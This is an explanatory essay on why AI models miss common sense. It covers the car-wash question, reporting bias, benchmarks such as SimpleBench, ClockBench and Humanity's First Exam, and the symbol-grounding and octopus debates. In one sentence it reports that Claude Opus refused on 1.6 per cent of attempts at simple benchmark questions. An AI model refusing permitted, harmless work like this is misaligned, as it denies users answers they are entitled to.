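A single question can't show how common such failures are. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions, five in each of 20 categories. One category has questions similar to the car-wash question, such as whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore when the boat needs repairing. Another tests whether the model will recommend a broken device, for example by telling someone whose internet connection is down to google a solution. Four Claude models and four GPT models answered without any special instructions, and another model marked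 the answers.

Accuracy ranged from 39.7 per cent for GPT-4o to 80.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning. Counting only the questions that a model got right on every run lowered Opus's score to 74 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 74.3 to 58. The models averaged only 40 per cent on questions related to the car-wash one, but 95 per cent on puzzles about exponential growth. People write puzzles about exponential growth, and Tang suggests that the models had met many of them in training, such as the one about lily pads that double in number every day.

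The scores for single categories are rough. Tang writes that each question was run ten times, but the totals imply three runs, which makes 15 answers per model in each category. Tang reports that extended reasoning lowered Opus's score by 20 points on questions about the scope of a word, but that is a difference of three answers. Tang also didn't test any people, so it is hard to tell whether the three questions that every model got wrong on every run are difficult or have a debatable answer key.

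### What people don't write down

In 2013, the computer scientists Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme named this problem reporting bias. People write down what is notable and leave out what is obvious, so how often text mentions something is a poor guide to how often it happens. In the text they examined, the word "murdered" appeared several times as often as "blinked", so a program that estimated frequency from these word counts would rank murder as more common than blinking.

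Plenty of writing recommends walking short distances to improve health, save money or help the climate, but hardly any of it mentions that a car must be present to be washed. A model could still infer this from stories in which somebody drives to a car wash, queues in the car and drives it home clean. So reporting bias is a reason to expect a model to know this less well than the advice to walk, but we can't tell from it whether the model lacks the knowledge altogether.

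Earlier researchers tried to write down common sense themselves. In 1959 John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", proposed a program that would reason from everyday facts expressed in logic. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project whose staff entered millions of such facts and rules by hand over the following decades. The work has no natural end, partly because everyday rules have so many exceptions. For example, people going to a car wash need to bring their car, unless they are only going to buy a gift card, ask about opening hours or apply for a job.

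In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed testing programs for common sense with Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. They reasoned that a program would need to know about trophies and suitcases to get both right. By 2019, language models scored about 90 per cent without hand-written rules like Cyc's. But word associations gave away the answer in some of the sentences, so the high scores were weaker evidence of common sense than the test's designers had hoped.

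### Missing, overridden or badly asked

The models may fail the car-wash question because they lack the relevant knowledge, because they have it but follow a more common pattern, or because the question is so odd that it misleads people too.

Reorganising the model's answer helps, which it shouldn't if the knowledge were missing. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times in each of six conditions. With no instructions, it was never right. When Jo supplied facts about the user's car, including where it was parked, it was right 30 per cent of the time. When Jo instead told it to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, it was right 85 per cent of the time, although this instruction contained no facts about cars. Sonnet had the knowledge and used it once it had spelled out the goal, much as extended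 reasoning helps models recall facts they have encoded.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, reach the same conclusion from a larger test, SaliTrap. Each of its 1,145 requests contains an impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, hidden among numbers that make the request look like a calculation problem. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8 per cent of the time, and eight models managed less than 30 per cent. Models did worse when a request contained more irrelevant numbers. The researchers also retested four of the models on cases where they had noticed the problem but gone along with the request anyway. Each of the four was right in over 90 per cent of these cases when asked about the underlying fact on its own.

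That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that has noticed a problem knows something about it. The follow-up left out answers that never mentioned the problem, which made up between 29 and 60 per cent of all answers from those four models. Some of these may reflect missing knowledge.

Missing knowledge is more likely in small models. EWoK (Elements of World Knowledge), a test that Anna Ivanova and colleagues published in 2024, checks whether a model can match simple situations with descriptions that fit them. All 20 of the open models they tried, with up to 70 billion parameters, did worse than people. The models did best on social interactions, such as helping and deceiving, and worst on physical and spatial relations, such as left and right. This may be because novels and forums often describe people helping and deceiving each other, but writers rarely mention details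 like which side of a lamp a chair is on. Today's models are far more capable, so the gap may have closed since then.

Li and colleagues measured how strongly the common pattern competes with the hidden requirement. They took seven open models and calculated, without letting them write out any reasoning, a score for each prompt:

score = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to each answer, so a positive score favours walking. The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for a car wash and, as a comparison, for a coffee shop. None of the seven models favoured driving to the car wash by about the same margin at every distance, as a model that reasoned from the need to bring the car would. In every model, the preference for walking fell with distance along a similar curve for both destinations, with the car-wash curve lower by a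 roughly constant amount. Six models favoured walking to a car wash 100 metres away and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, largely because of the distance, as with the coffee shop.

The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. But it favoured walking only weakly even when the coffee was 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to make it favour driving. In Wunderlich's test, where it had to give its reasoning, it chose to drive in only one of ten runs.

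These curves are consistent with a common pattern overriding the relevant knowledge, but they don't prove it. The constant difference between the two curves shows that mentioning a car wash has some effect. That effect could come from knowledge that the car must be there, or merely from the word "car" making the word "drive" more probable.

The third explanation, that the question is misleading, is partly right. Somebody who asks whether to walk or drive normally has a choice, so a helpful listener may assume that the car is already at the car wash or that the trip has some other purpose. More than a quarter of Rapidata's participants chose to walk, but they were answering a single question by picking one of two buttons. Li and colleagues paid trained raters $35 an hour to judge a set of questions with similar hidden requirements, and the raters chose the workable action 96.5 per cent of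 the time. This figure overstates the raters' accuracy, because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed. It still suggests that people who choose to walk are mostly answering in haste, and they may well be following the same rule of thumb about short distances as the models.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model can also get the car-wash question right without considering the car, if it has a habit of recommending the more cautious option. To detect this, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 questions in two versions that differ by a few words at most. In one version a hidden requirement applies, and in the other it doesn't. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for instance, turns an object that is too heavy to carry into one that isn't. The measure is:

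selectivity = p(A) − p(R)

Here p(A) is how often the model chooses the action that the requirement calls for when the requirement applies, and p(R) is how often it chooses that action after the requirement has been removed. A perfect model scores 1. A model that always recommends driving scores 0, however well it does on the car-wash question. These are the results for four of the ten models, as they stood in July 2026:

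| | p(A) | p(R) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Most of the models noticed most of the hidden requirements. Their more common mistake was to act on a requirement that didn't apply. A test made only of trick questions would not detect this mistake. The models missed the requirement more often in car-wash questions, where an object has to be at the destination. On these, p(A) averaged 0.73, against 0.92 or more for every other type. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, models chose to drive only 46 per cent of the time on average.

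DeepSeek V4 Pro's results depended heavily on the test. It beat the human raters on CORE-100 but avoided only 14.4 per cent of the traps in SaliTrap. Wu and colleagues selected SaliTrap's requests because a strong model had failed them, so the scores show how badly models can do but are a poor guide to how often users will encounter failures. SaliTrap's requests also call for a plan or a calculation, while CORE-100 presents two actions side by side, which makes it easier to notice that there is a choice to make.

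### How SimpleBench scores passed the human figure

SimpleBench has tested everyday reasoning since 2024, which makes it a better guide to progress. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, it has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and trick wording. Each question has six options, and a model's score is its average over five runs. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports that nine people without specialist training averaged 83.7 per cent. On SimpleBench's leaderboard from November 2025, GPT-4o scores 17.8 per cent, barely above the roughly 17 per cent expected from random guessing.

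| | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | September 2026 | 86.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |
| Nine people | | 83.7% |

The June score comes from a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko, and the September scores come from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), which copied them from the leaderboard on 8 September. In mid-November, the introduction on SimpleBench's own site still listed Claude Fable as the top model, at 81.9 per cent, but that introduction tends to be out of date. A year earlier, it described a test of 13 models, while the leaderboard below it listed 51.

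In two years, models went from half the human score to slightly above it. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain such a large rise, since an early version of the Simple Bench site described the questions as fully private. The rise is strong evidence that models have become much better at noticing the obvious in general, and it refutes the claim that ordinary people beat every model on this test.

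This comparison doesn't establish that the best models now have more common sense than people. The nine participants answered 25 questions each, as Tabbit notes, for a total of 225 answers. Even if every answer were independent, the margin of error would be about five points either way, so the human average could plausibly be from 79 to 89 per cent. The early version of the site put it at 90 per cent or more. With 225 answers spread over 213 questions, most questions had only one human answer, too few to show which ones people find confusing.

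The multiple-choice format also helps the models, because one of the six options is always right. A user who asks for a plan doesn't provide a list that includes the objection the model should raise. The standard prompt also tells the model that it is an expert who always picks "the most realistic answer", and few people begin an everyday question that way. An average over five runs doesn't measure how many questions a model gets right every time.

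### The argument that common sense won't emerge from data

Sceptics have long argued that more data will not solve this problem. In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, an essay from around the end of 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis rejected three shortcuts. Simulating physics, as video games do, works only with an accurate model and precise measurements, which people rarely have when they decide whether a shelf will hold. Language models trained on vast amounts of text kept making elementary mistakes, such as writing that an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the earth. Video generators produced convincing pictures that broke physical laws. Marcus and Davis wrote that "any one example can be fixed", but new ones kept appearing because nobody had found a robust solution. In their view, AI needs methods designed for reasoning about objects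 and people that persist through time, and agents would not work well until AI made major progress on common sense.

It is hard to argue that everyday reasoning, at least in text, can't emerge from training. The best evidence that it can comes from SimpleBench, where the top score has more than doubled since o1-preview. The highest-scoring models are still language models that learn from data, with no hand-built theory of objects. The same approach also succeeded on Winograd schemas.

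Marcus and Davis's complaint about reliability has held up better. The tyre question is about as simple as the car-wash question, and models in use in July 2026 failed it about half the time. Li and colleagues did not test the models that lead SimpleBench, but these may do better. None of these tests shows whether a system can handle real objects, which was a large part of Marcus and Davis's argument.

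### Whether famous failures get fixed one by one

The original car-wash question is now nearly useless as a test. Thousands of people have posted it with the answer and an explanation, so any model with training data from after February 2026 may just recall the answer. These posts spell out the missing common sense only for car washes, so they are a narrow fix, like adding easy boards to the training data of Bhatia's puzzle model.

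General instructions are a less reliable remedy than they first appear, because they can become less effective inside a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested the same step-by-step instruction on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model answered correctly 100 times out of 100 when given the instruction on its own. When the instruction was part of a longer prompt of the kind that companies use in their products, the model answered correctly 0 times out of 20 with one version of the prompt and 6 times out of 20 with another.

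Wu and colleagues found that telling models to check whether a task is feasible helped a great deal on SaliTrap. But every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that called every task infeasible would also score well. Li and colleagues tested three general instructions on four models using their paired questions, and only one of the 12 combinations of instruction and model clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most obvious resource was unavailable, raised the rate at which DeepSeek R1 acted on requirements that didn't apply from 12 to 43 per cent.

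The evidence so far suggests that models have improved both at common sense in general and on particular well-known puzzles. The rise in scores on SimpleBench's private questions must mostly reflect general improvement, while the near-perfect scores on lily-pad puzzles probably owe a lot to practice on those puzzles. When a model trained since the car wash question became famous answers it correctly, an easy test shows which kind of improvement is responsible. A model that has improved generally will also recommend driving to the tyre shop across the street, and walking to the car wash when the user only needs a gift card.

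## Reading clocks and counting objects in pictures

Training on pictures does not fully get round reporting bias, people's habit of leaving the obvious out of what they write. A photograph of a kitchen shows details that writers often omit, such as how full the glasses are, which drawer is open and what time it is by the clock on the wall. But models learn to interpret pictures largely from the words that people attach to them, and those words also leave things out.

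### How a model learns from captions

A language model can only process lists of numbers, so other software has to turn a picture into such lists. In a common design, this software cuts the picture into small squares called patches. For example, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, gives 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 in total. A separate network, the image encoder, converts each patch into a list of numbers that also reflects the patches around it. The language model then receives these lists in its context, much as it receives tokens of text.

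The encoder has to learn which details to keep. In 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, an influential method that trained an image encoder on 400 million pictures and their accompanying text from the internet. In each round of training, the model received a large batch of pictures and captions and had to match each caption to its picture. This taught the encoder to keep the details that helped with the matching. Developers commonly join an encoder like this to a language model and train the two together to produce text about pictures.

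To match a picture to the caption "antique clock on the wall of a railway station", the encoder has to tell clocks from signs and old clocks from new ones. It doesn't need to register the position of the hands, because the caption would fit equally well at noon and at half past four. People rarely put the time in a caption, since anyone looking at the picture can see it. For the same reason, they write "a bowl of cherries" and not "a bowl of 23 cherries". A model can therefore train on a huge number of clock pictures, very few of which come with the correct time.

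In 2024 Shengbang Tong and colleagues looked for details that this kind of training loses. They collected pairs of pictures that look plainly different to a person but CLIP converts into nearly the same numbers. Some pairs, for example, differ mainly in which way an animal is facing. The leading models of the time often gave wrong answers to questions about those differences.

Current models still miss details that a caption would leave out. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a photograph of horses pulling ploughs, with a question about whether the chains are bearing the plough's weight. They are, and they are visibly taut. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered three times out of three that the chains hung slack. Elorian picked the example because the models failed it, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are. Captions would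 be little help here because someone captioning the photograph would mention the horses rather than the tension in the chains.

### Clocks and ten past ten

Even the clock pictures that models do train on are a skewed sample. Advertisers usually photograph watches at about 10:10, because the hands then frame the maker's name without covering it. A dial can show 720 different times to the nearest minute, but a large share of commercial watch pictures show 10:10 or a time close to it. A model that always guesses 10:10 will be right far more often than one that always guesses some other time. Image generators also tend to draw clocks showing 10:10, according to Briefly's *AI can't generate correct analog clocks to tell time, and here's why*.

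In 2025 the technologist Alek Safar built ClockBench, a test of clock reading. He made 180 clocks from scratch to avoid overlap with training data, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. The clocks have 36 designs, with Roman or Arabic numerals and various orientations, and the test has 720 questions about them. Models have to read the time or recognise that the hands show an impossible one, add or subtract time, rotate a hand by some angle, and convert the time to another time zone. Five people averaged 89.1 per cent, and the best of 11 models scored 13.3 per cent.

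Scores have risen since. Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL 235B Instruct leads with 39.4 per cent on the leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, which lists models up to about late 2025. In April 2026 the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, gave scores of 50.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 90.1 per cent for people (Agarwal, 2026, *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*). GPT-6 and Gemini 4 have been released since then and do much better than their predecessors on other picture tests, so the clock score is probably out of date.

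Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* mentions two possible explanations for the low scores: training sets may contain too few pictures of clocks, and clocks are hard to describe accurately in words. The web has many pictures of clocks, so the shortage is more likely to be of pictures that show varied times and have the time written next to them.

A program can draw any number of labelled clocks, but training on them has not fully solved the problem. IPTC (2026), a research centre at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, divides clock reading into finding the hands, judging their direction and translating that into a time. In 2025, Tairan Fu and colleagues at the centre trained GPT-4.1 further on labelled clocks. The model got better at reading clocks like those in its new training data, but still had trouble with distorted dials and unusual hands.

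*How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* reports that Claude models read a dial almost perfectly when the tip of the pointer reached the labels, but that their accuracy fell sharply when the pointer stopped short, as an hour hand does. A person extends the line by eye without noticing. The models evidently knew what dials and labels were for, so they lacked this visual skill rather than a fact about clocks.

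### Dogs with five legs

A model can also answer a question about a picture correctly without using the picture. Nearly all dogs have four legs, so "four" is a safe answer when a model is asked how many legs a dog has, and testers can't tell from an ordinary photograph whether the model counted. They can find out by altering the photograph to add a fifth leg.

An Vo and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2025, using pictures of animals with an extra leg, an Adidas-like logo with an extra stripe, and altered flags, chessboards and optical illusions. Models that were right about the familiar originals averaged about 17 per cent accuracy on the altered versions, and most of their wrong answers would have been right for the original. Telling them to rely only on the image, or to check their answer, barely helped. As with the car wash, a common pattern overrode the relevant information, though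 here that information was visible in the picture.

The models in that study are now well over a year old. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test from Google, 8 per cent of wrong answers came from models solving the familiar version of a question or accepting a false premise instead of noticing the changed detail. These cases include text questions, such as a well-known riddle with its key condition altered. The problem still exists, but it accounts for only a small part of current models' mistakes on simple tasks.

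### Humanity's First Exam

The name is a play on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Kelly and colleagues wanted questions that anyone could answer and that would be shocking for a leading model to get wrong. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

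The 544 prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has one original, called the seed, and three variants that test the same skill with different names, layouts or pictures. Seventy-nine families include pictures and 57 are text only. The researchers gave each prompt six times to 18 models, without tools such as web search or code execution.

The main score is a stricter form of pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. It requires four successes on each of the four prompts, 16 in all. If c₁ to c₄ are the numbers of correct answers in six attempts at each prompt, then for one family:

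family score = [C(c₁, 4) × C(c₂, 4) × C(c₃, 4) × C(c₄, 4)] / C(6, 4)⁴

If a model makes one mistake in its 24 attempts at a family, three prompts contribute a factor of 1 and the fourth contributes C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15. The family score is 0.33, although the model answered 96 per cent of the attempts correctly.

That is why models with similar accuracy can end up far apart. These are the results for the top five models and three others, with the two right-hand columns giving the family score on particular kinds of task:

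| | Single attempts | Family score | Mathematics and symbols | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
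| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

The top five were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts, but their family scores averaged 85.8 per cent. All five got at least one answer right in every family.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers from all 18 models. The largest groups were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 per cent). More than half of the counting errors were near misses, such as being off by one, and the models often miscounted partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring. A language model assigned these causes, so the shares are approximate, though a second model put the share for visual perception at 72 per cent. The share is high partly because 58 per cent of the prompts include a picture, but picture prompts still produced about twice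 as many wrong answers per prompt as text prompts.

Some failures were unrelated to perception or knowledge. Opus refused to answer on 1.6 per cent of attempts, which lowered its family score by 4.4 points. Small models sometimes worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

Models mostly did not fail all four prompts in a counting family, as they would if they couldn't count at all. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score of 80.5 per cent is only slightly above the 77.4 per cent expected if its failures on related prompts were independent. But different models did tend to fail the same prompt. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, on 78 of 108 attempts in total, while the other three prompts produced only 11 failures between them. Something about that variant made models fail even though they could handle nearly identical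 prompts, which a missing skill doesn't explain well.

### How the choice of questions affects the scores

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They chose the variants in a similar way, using two more models. This selection makes the scores lower than they would be on everyday questions, as it does for the impossible requests in SaliTrap. If a model gets 20 of 1,000 ordinary questions wrong, its error rate is 2 per cent. If a test-maker then keeps only the 100 questions that some model has failed, including those 20, the same model's error rate on the test is 20 per cent.

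The selection also disadvantages the models on the panel, since some prompts were included only because one of those models got them wrong. Comparing the panel models with later ones would therefore exaggerate progress. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6.2 Sol is fairer, because neither was on the panel. Their family scores were 54.2 and 86.9 per cent, so the improvement within 2026 is large even without that bias.

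*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, seems to show much worse performance. It has 2,876 questions about images, each included only after three people agreed on the right answer. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, got 65.6 per cent right at least once in three attempts. On counting it scored 27.5 per cent, and no other model did better. Yet the same model got whole families of vision prompts right 73.9 per cent of the time on Humanity's First Exam, where a single mistake lowers the score sharply.

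Much of the difference probably comes from Su and colleagues' stricter selection of questions. They removed those that models had already mastered, to keep the test challenging for the models they were evaluating. A prompt could enter Humanity's First Exam if one small, cheap model got it wrong once. The tests also differ in content, as more than 70 per cent of Su and colleagues' questions involve reading text or interpreting structured images such as charts. A score of 27.5 per cent on counting shows that there are many pictures in which people can count the objects and models can't, but not that models miscount most of the time.

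*Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses questions from students on an AI course, who had to find ones that seemed easy for people but that the chatbots of October 2025 got wrong. After cleaning, 235 were left. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 83.3 per cent of the text questions right and 66.9 per cent of the questions about pictures. The gap was wider for GPT-5.5, at about 84 and 58.7 per cent. No model exceeded 60 per cent on counting objects. Some tasks required a drawing, such as a dog with five legs, and the best image generator succeeded on 54.8 per cent of those. All these models predate GPT-6, but newer tests also show that pictures are harder than text and that counting is especially hard.

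People also make more mistakes on simple tasks than one might expect. Kelly and colleagues kept only seeds that at least three of four people got right, and even on those, people's individual answers were correct 90.8 per cent of the time. Someone with that accuracy whose mistakes were random would get all four prompts in a family right only about 68 per cent of the time on a single pass (0.908⁴ ≈ 0.68). The best models now make fewer mistakes on these tasks than the people did.

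People and models make different mistakes, though. On all 315 candidate seeds, people did best on vision, at 84 per cent, and worst on mathematics and symbols, at 76. On the final seeds, the models' scores ranged from 98 per cent on mathematics and symbols to 83 on vision. Three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. A user who judges a model by what people find easy will therefore tend to trust it on the wrong tasks, as with Bhatia's puzzle model.

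### Why longer reasoning helps less with pictures

Kelly and colleagues ran the models with more and less extended reasoning. Averaged over the 18 models, more reasoning raised scores by 28.5 points on following constraints and 29.7 on logical deduction, but by only 1.9 on counting objects. With less reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent on mathematics and symbols, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent on vision.

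In a text problem, the exact wording stays in the context, so the model can write out an intermediate result, compare it with the question and correct a slip. In a picture problem, the model still reasons in text, but it starts from what the encoder passed on. If the encoder has merged two overlapping keys into one, more reasoning won't separate them. ClockBench's site offers a similar hypothesis, that reading a clock requires reasoning within visual space rather than in words. On its leaderboard, the "Thinking" version of Qwen 3-VL 235B scored 14.4 per cent, while the plain version scored 39.4 per cent. The two versions also had different training, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

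This explanation can't be complete, because reasoning does help some models with pictures. Claude Sonnet 5.5's family score on vision rose from 35.9 to 55.7 per cent with more reasoning. Since reasoning can't recover details that a model never received, the encoder must have passed on the useful details, and the model failed to use them when it answered quickly, much as models fail to recall facts they have encoded. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's score, however, fell from 62.1 to 47.9 per cent with more reasoning.

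### Counting letters

The input format causes a similar problem with text. In 2024 people noticed that leading chatbots often said there were two r's in "strawberry". A language model receives text as tokens rather than individual letters. It might get the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", each represented by a number that doesn't show its spelling. A person can look at the word and count, but the model has to have learned how each token is spelled, from material such as spelling lists and words that someone has typed letter by letter.

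The failure came from both the format, which hid the letters, and the data, which contained relatively few statements about spelling because readers can see how a word is spelled. Santelmo and colleagues likewise suggest that tokens may partly explain why models have difficulty manipulating individual characters.

Models can get round this limit with extended reasoning. A model that writes "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y" turns each letter into its own token and can then count the letters. On the family of tasks in Humanity's First Exam that involve reordering, reversing or editing strings, more reasoning raised the score by an average of 26 points. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 98.3 per cent on the group that includes these tasks, so the best models have largely closed this gap.

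Giving a model the same information in another form, without new training, can help show whether it is limited by the format or by a gap in its data. If it can count the r's in a word once someone puts hyphens between the letters, it could already count, and the format was the obstacle. With a picture, someone can crop and enlarge the part that matters. Some systems can now do this themselves while they reason. Kelly and colleagues ruled this out by banning tools, so the same models may do better in products that allow it. Enlarging should help with a bunch of small, overlapping keys. It would probably help less with the plough chains if the model's training data rarely paired pictures of chains with words about whether they were taut.

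## Knowing colour, smell and texture from words

A model trained only on text can describe lemons as yellow, vinegar as sharp-smelling and velvet as rougher when stroked the wrong way. People often write about such things, so the model has plenty of data on them, but none of it comes from the senses. This makes colour, smell and texture useful for studying the effect of grounding, the connection between data and perception or action. If a text-only model does badly on colour, a lack of relevant text is unlikely to be the main reason.

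### The symbol grounding problem

The best-known argument that words are not enough comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything beyond what people read into them. He had in mind programs like Cyc, which apply explicit rules to symbols. Such a program can turn "X is a lemon" into "X is yellow" by matching the shapes of the symbols, and it would work just as well if somebody replaced each word with a random number.

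Harnad compares a program that only manipulates symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more characters, so the person would never learn what any of them mean. Someone who already speaks another language might make some progress, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts, because they know what people tend to write about.

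The claim that the machine handles symbols purely by their shape doesn't fit language models well. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was criticising only symbolic AI. A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, and training gives similar numbers to words that people use in similar ways, so "lemon" ends up near "lime". But the tokens are still as arbitrary as the characters in the dictionary, so the worry remains.

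Text does link symbols only to other symbols, but a large body of text contains much more information than a dictionary because it shows how people use each word. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) mentions software that matches the words of two languages by their patterns of use, without being given any translations in advance. This is roughly the codebreaker's task, and the software did it with no experience of the world. However, it matched words only to other words and did not connect the word for "lemon" to the fruit itself.

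Defenders of symbolic AI replied that one could simply connect the program to the world, for instance with a camera. Harnad thought this missed the difficulty, since working out which things a symbol refers to is most of what a mind does. He proposed a system that keeps copies of the patterns objects cast on its senses and uses them to judge how alike two horses look. It then learns which features separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attaches the word "horse" to those features. He suggested that neural networks could do this learning. Image encoders like CLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions, are fairly close to what he described.

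On this account, people can learn most words without direct experience of what they describe. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from one sentence. But Harnad denies that a system can start from sentences alone. In a later essay, *Language writ large*, he says that language models completely lack sensory and bodily grounding, and suggests that some of their apparent coherence comes from constraints within language that take effect at very large scale.

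### The octopus argument

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) made a similar case against language models in particular. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it learns to predict the replies so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of the speakers.

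In a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, an octopus that has learned only the patterns in two people's messages impersonates one of them. It manages small talk with the other person. When she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how it went, the octopus can only send something vague and encouraging, because it doesn't know which objects "coconut" and "rope" refer to. Finally, she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail here.

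They argue that the meaning of an expression is its relation to what a speaker intends to convey, which is usually about something outside language. A language model's training data contains only the expressions, which don't carry enough information to work out that relation. They conclude that a model that learns only from text cannot learn meaning, no matter how much text it gets.

Piantadosi and Hill argue for conceptual role theory, in which a word gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. They reject the idea that meaning depends on links to objects. "Justice" has no object to point at, and people would still recognise postage stamps that were made of glass, larger than a house or only online. Something is a stamp because you pay for it and it gets a letter delivered, so the word's meaning comes mainly from its relations to concepts such as payment, letter and delivery.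 Text contains a lot of evidence about those relations.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another reply, which Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen made in 2024. They argue that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because they belong to a community with a history of using the name. Models trained on that community's writing may be able to refer to things in the same way.

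Neither reply would help the octopus find a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill accept this and say the octopus lacks parts of the concept, such as physical appearance. Bender and Koller accept that models learn something useful about similarity between words. Much of the dispute is therefore about what to call "meaning", and the two sides hardly disagree about which tasks the octopus could do.

Bender and Koller's argument assumes that training data contains only expressions. That was fair in 2020, but most leading models now also learn from pictures, people's ratings and the results of running code. Bender and Koller say their argument doesn't cover a model whose data includes such things. They allow that even a collection of computer code might contain partial grounding, if it includes tests that pair inputs with the right outputs. The argument still applies to smell and touch, for which language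 models generally have no data except words.

It is harder to settle by reasoning alone whether text contains too little information to reveal what it is about. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which is possible because gravity causes the movements. People's concepts likewise cause what they write. Bender and Koller tested their prediction by typing the bear emergency into GPT-2, a 2019 model, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, so the octopus argument has failed as a forecast of what language models would be able to say. The web, though, contains a great deal of writing by people who have met bears, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages.

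*Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey, taken before ChatGPT came out, in which about half of language-technology researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Ellie Pavlick argues that the question should be treated as empirical, and that if the concepts of a grounded system and an ungrounded one don't differ measurably, there is little reason to say that grounding matters.

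### The shape of colour in text

Colour suits such tests because psychologists have measured how similar colours look to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used a standard three-dimensional map of colour, with axes running from dark to light, red to green and blue to yellow. The distance between two colours on the map corresponds to how different they look. The researchers placed each of the 18 most common colour words on the map using the names that 51 Americans had given to 330 colour samples.

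They then gave the words to three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, in sentences like "the skirt is red", and extracted the numbers each model computed for each word. For every pair of words, such as "pink" and "purple", they had one score for how similar the models' numbers were and another for how similar the colours look. If text contains the structure of colour, the two sets of scores should rank the pairs in a similar order.

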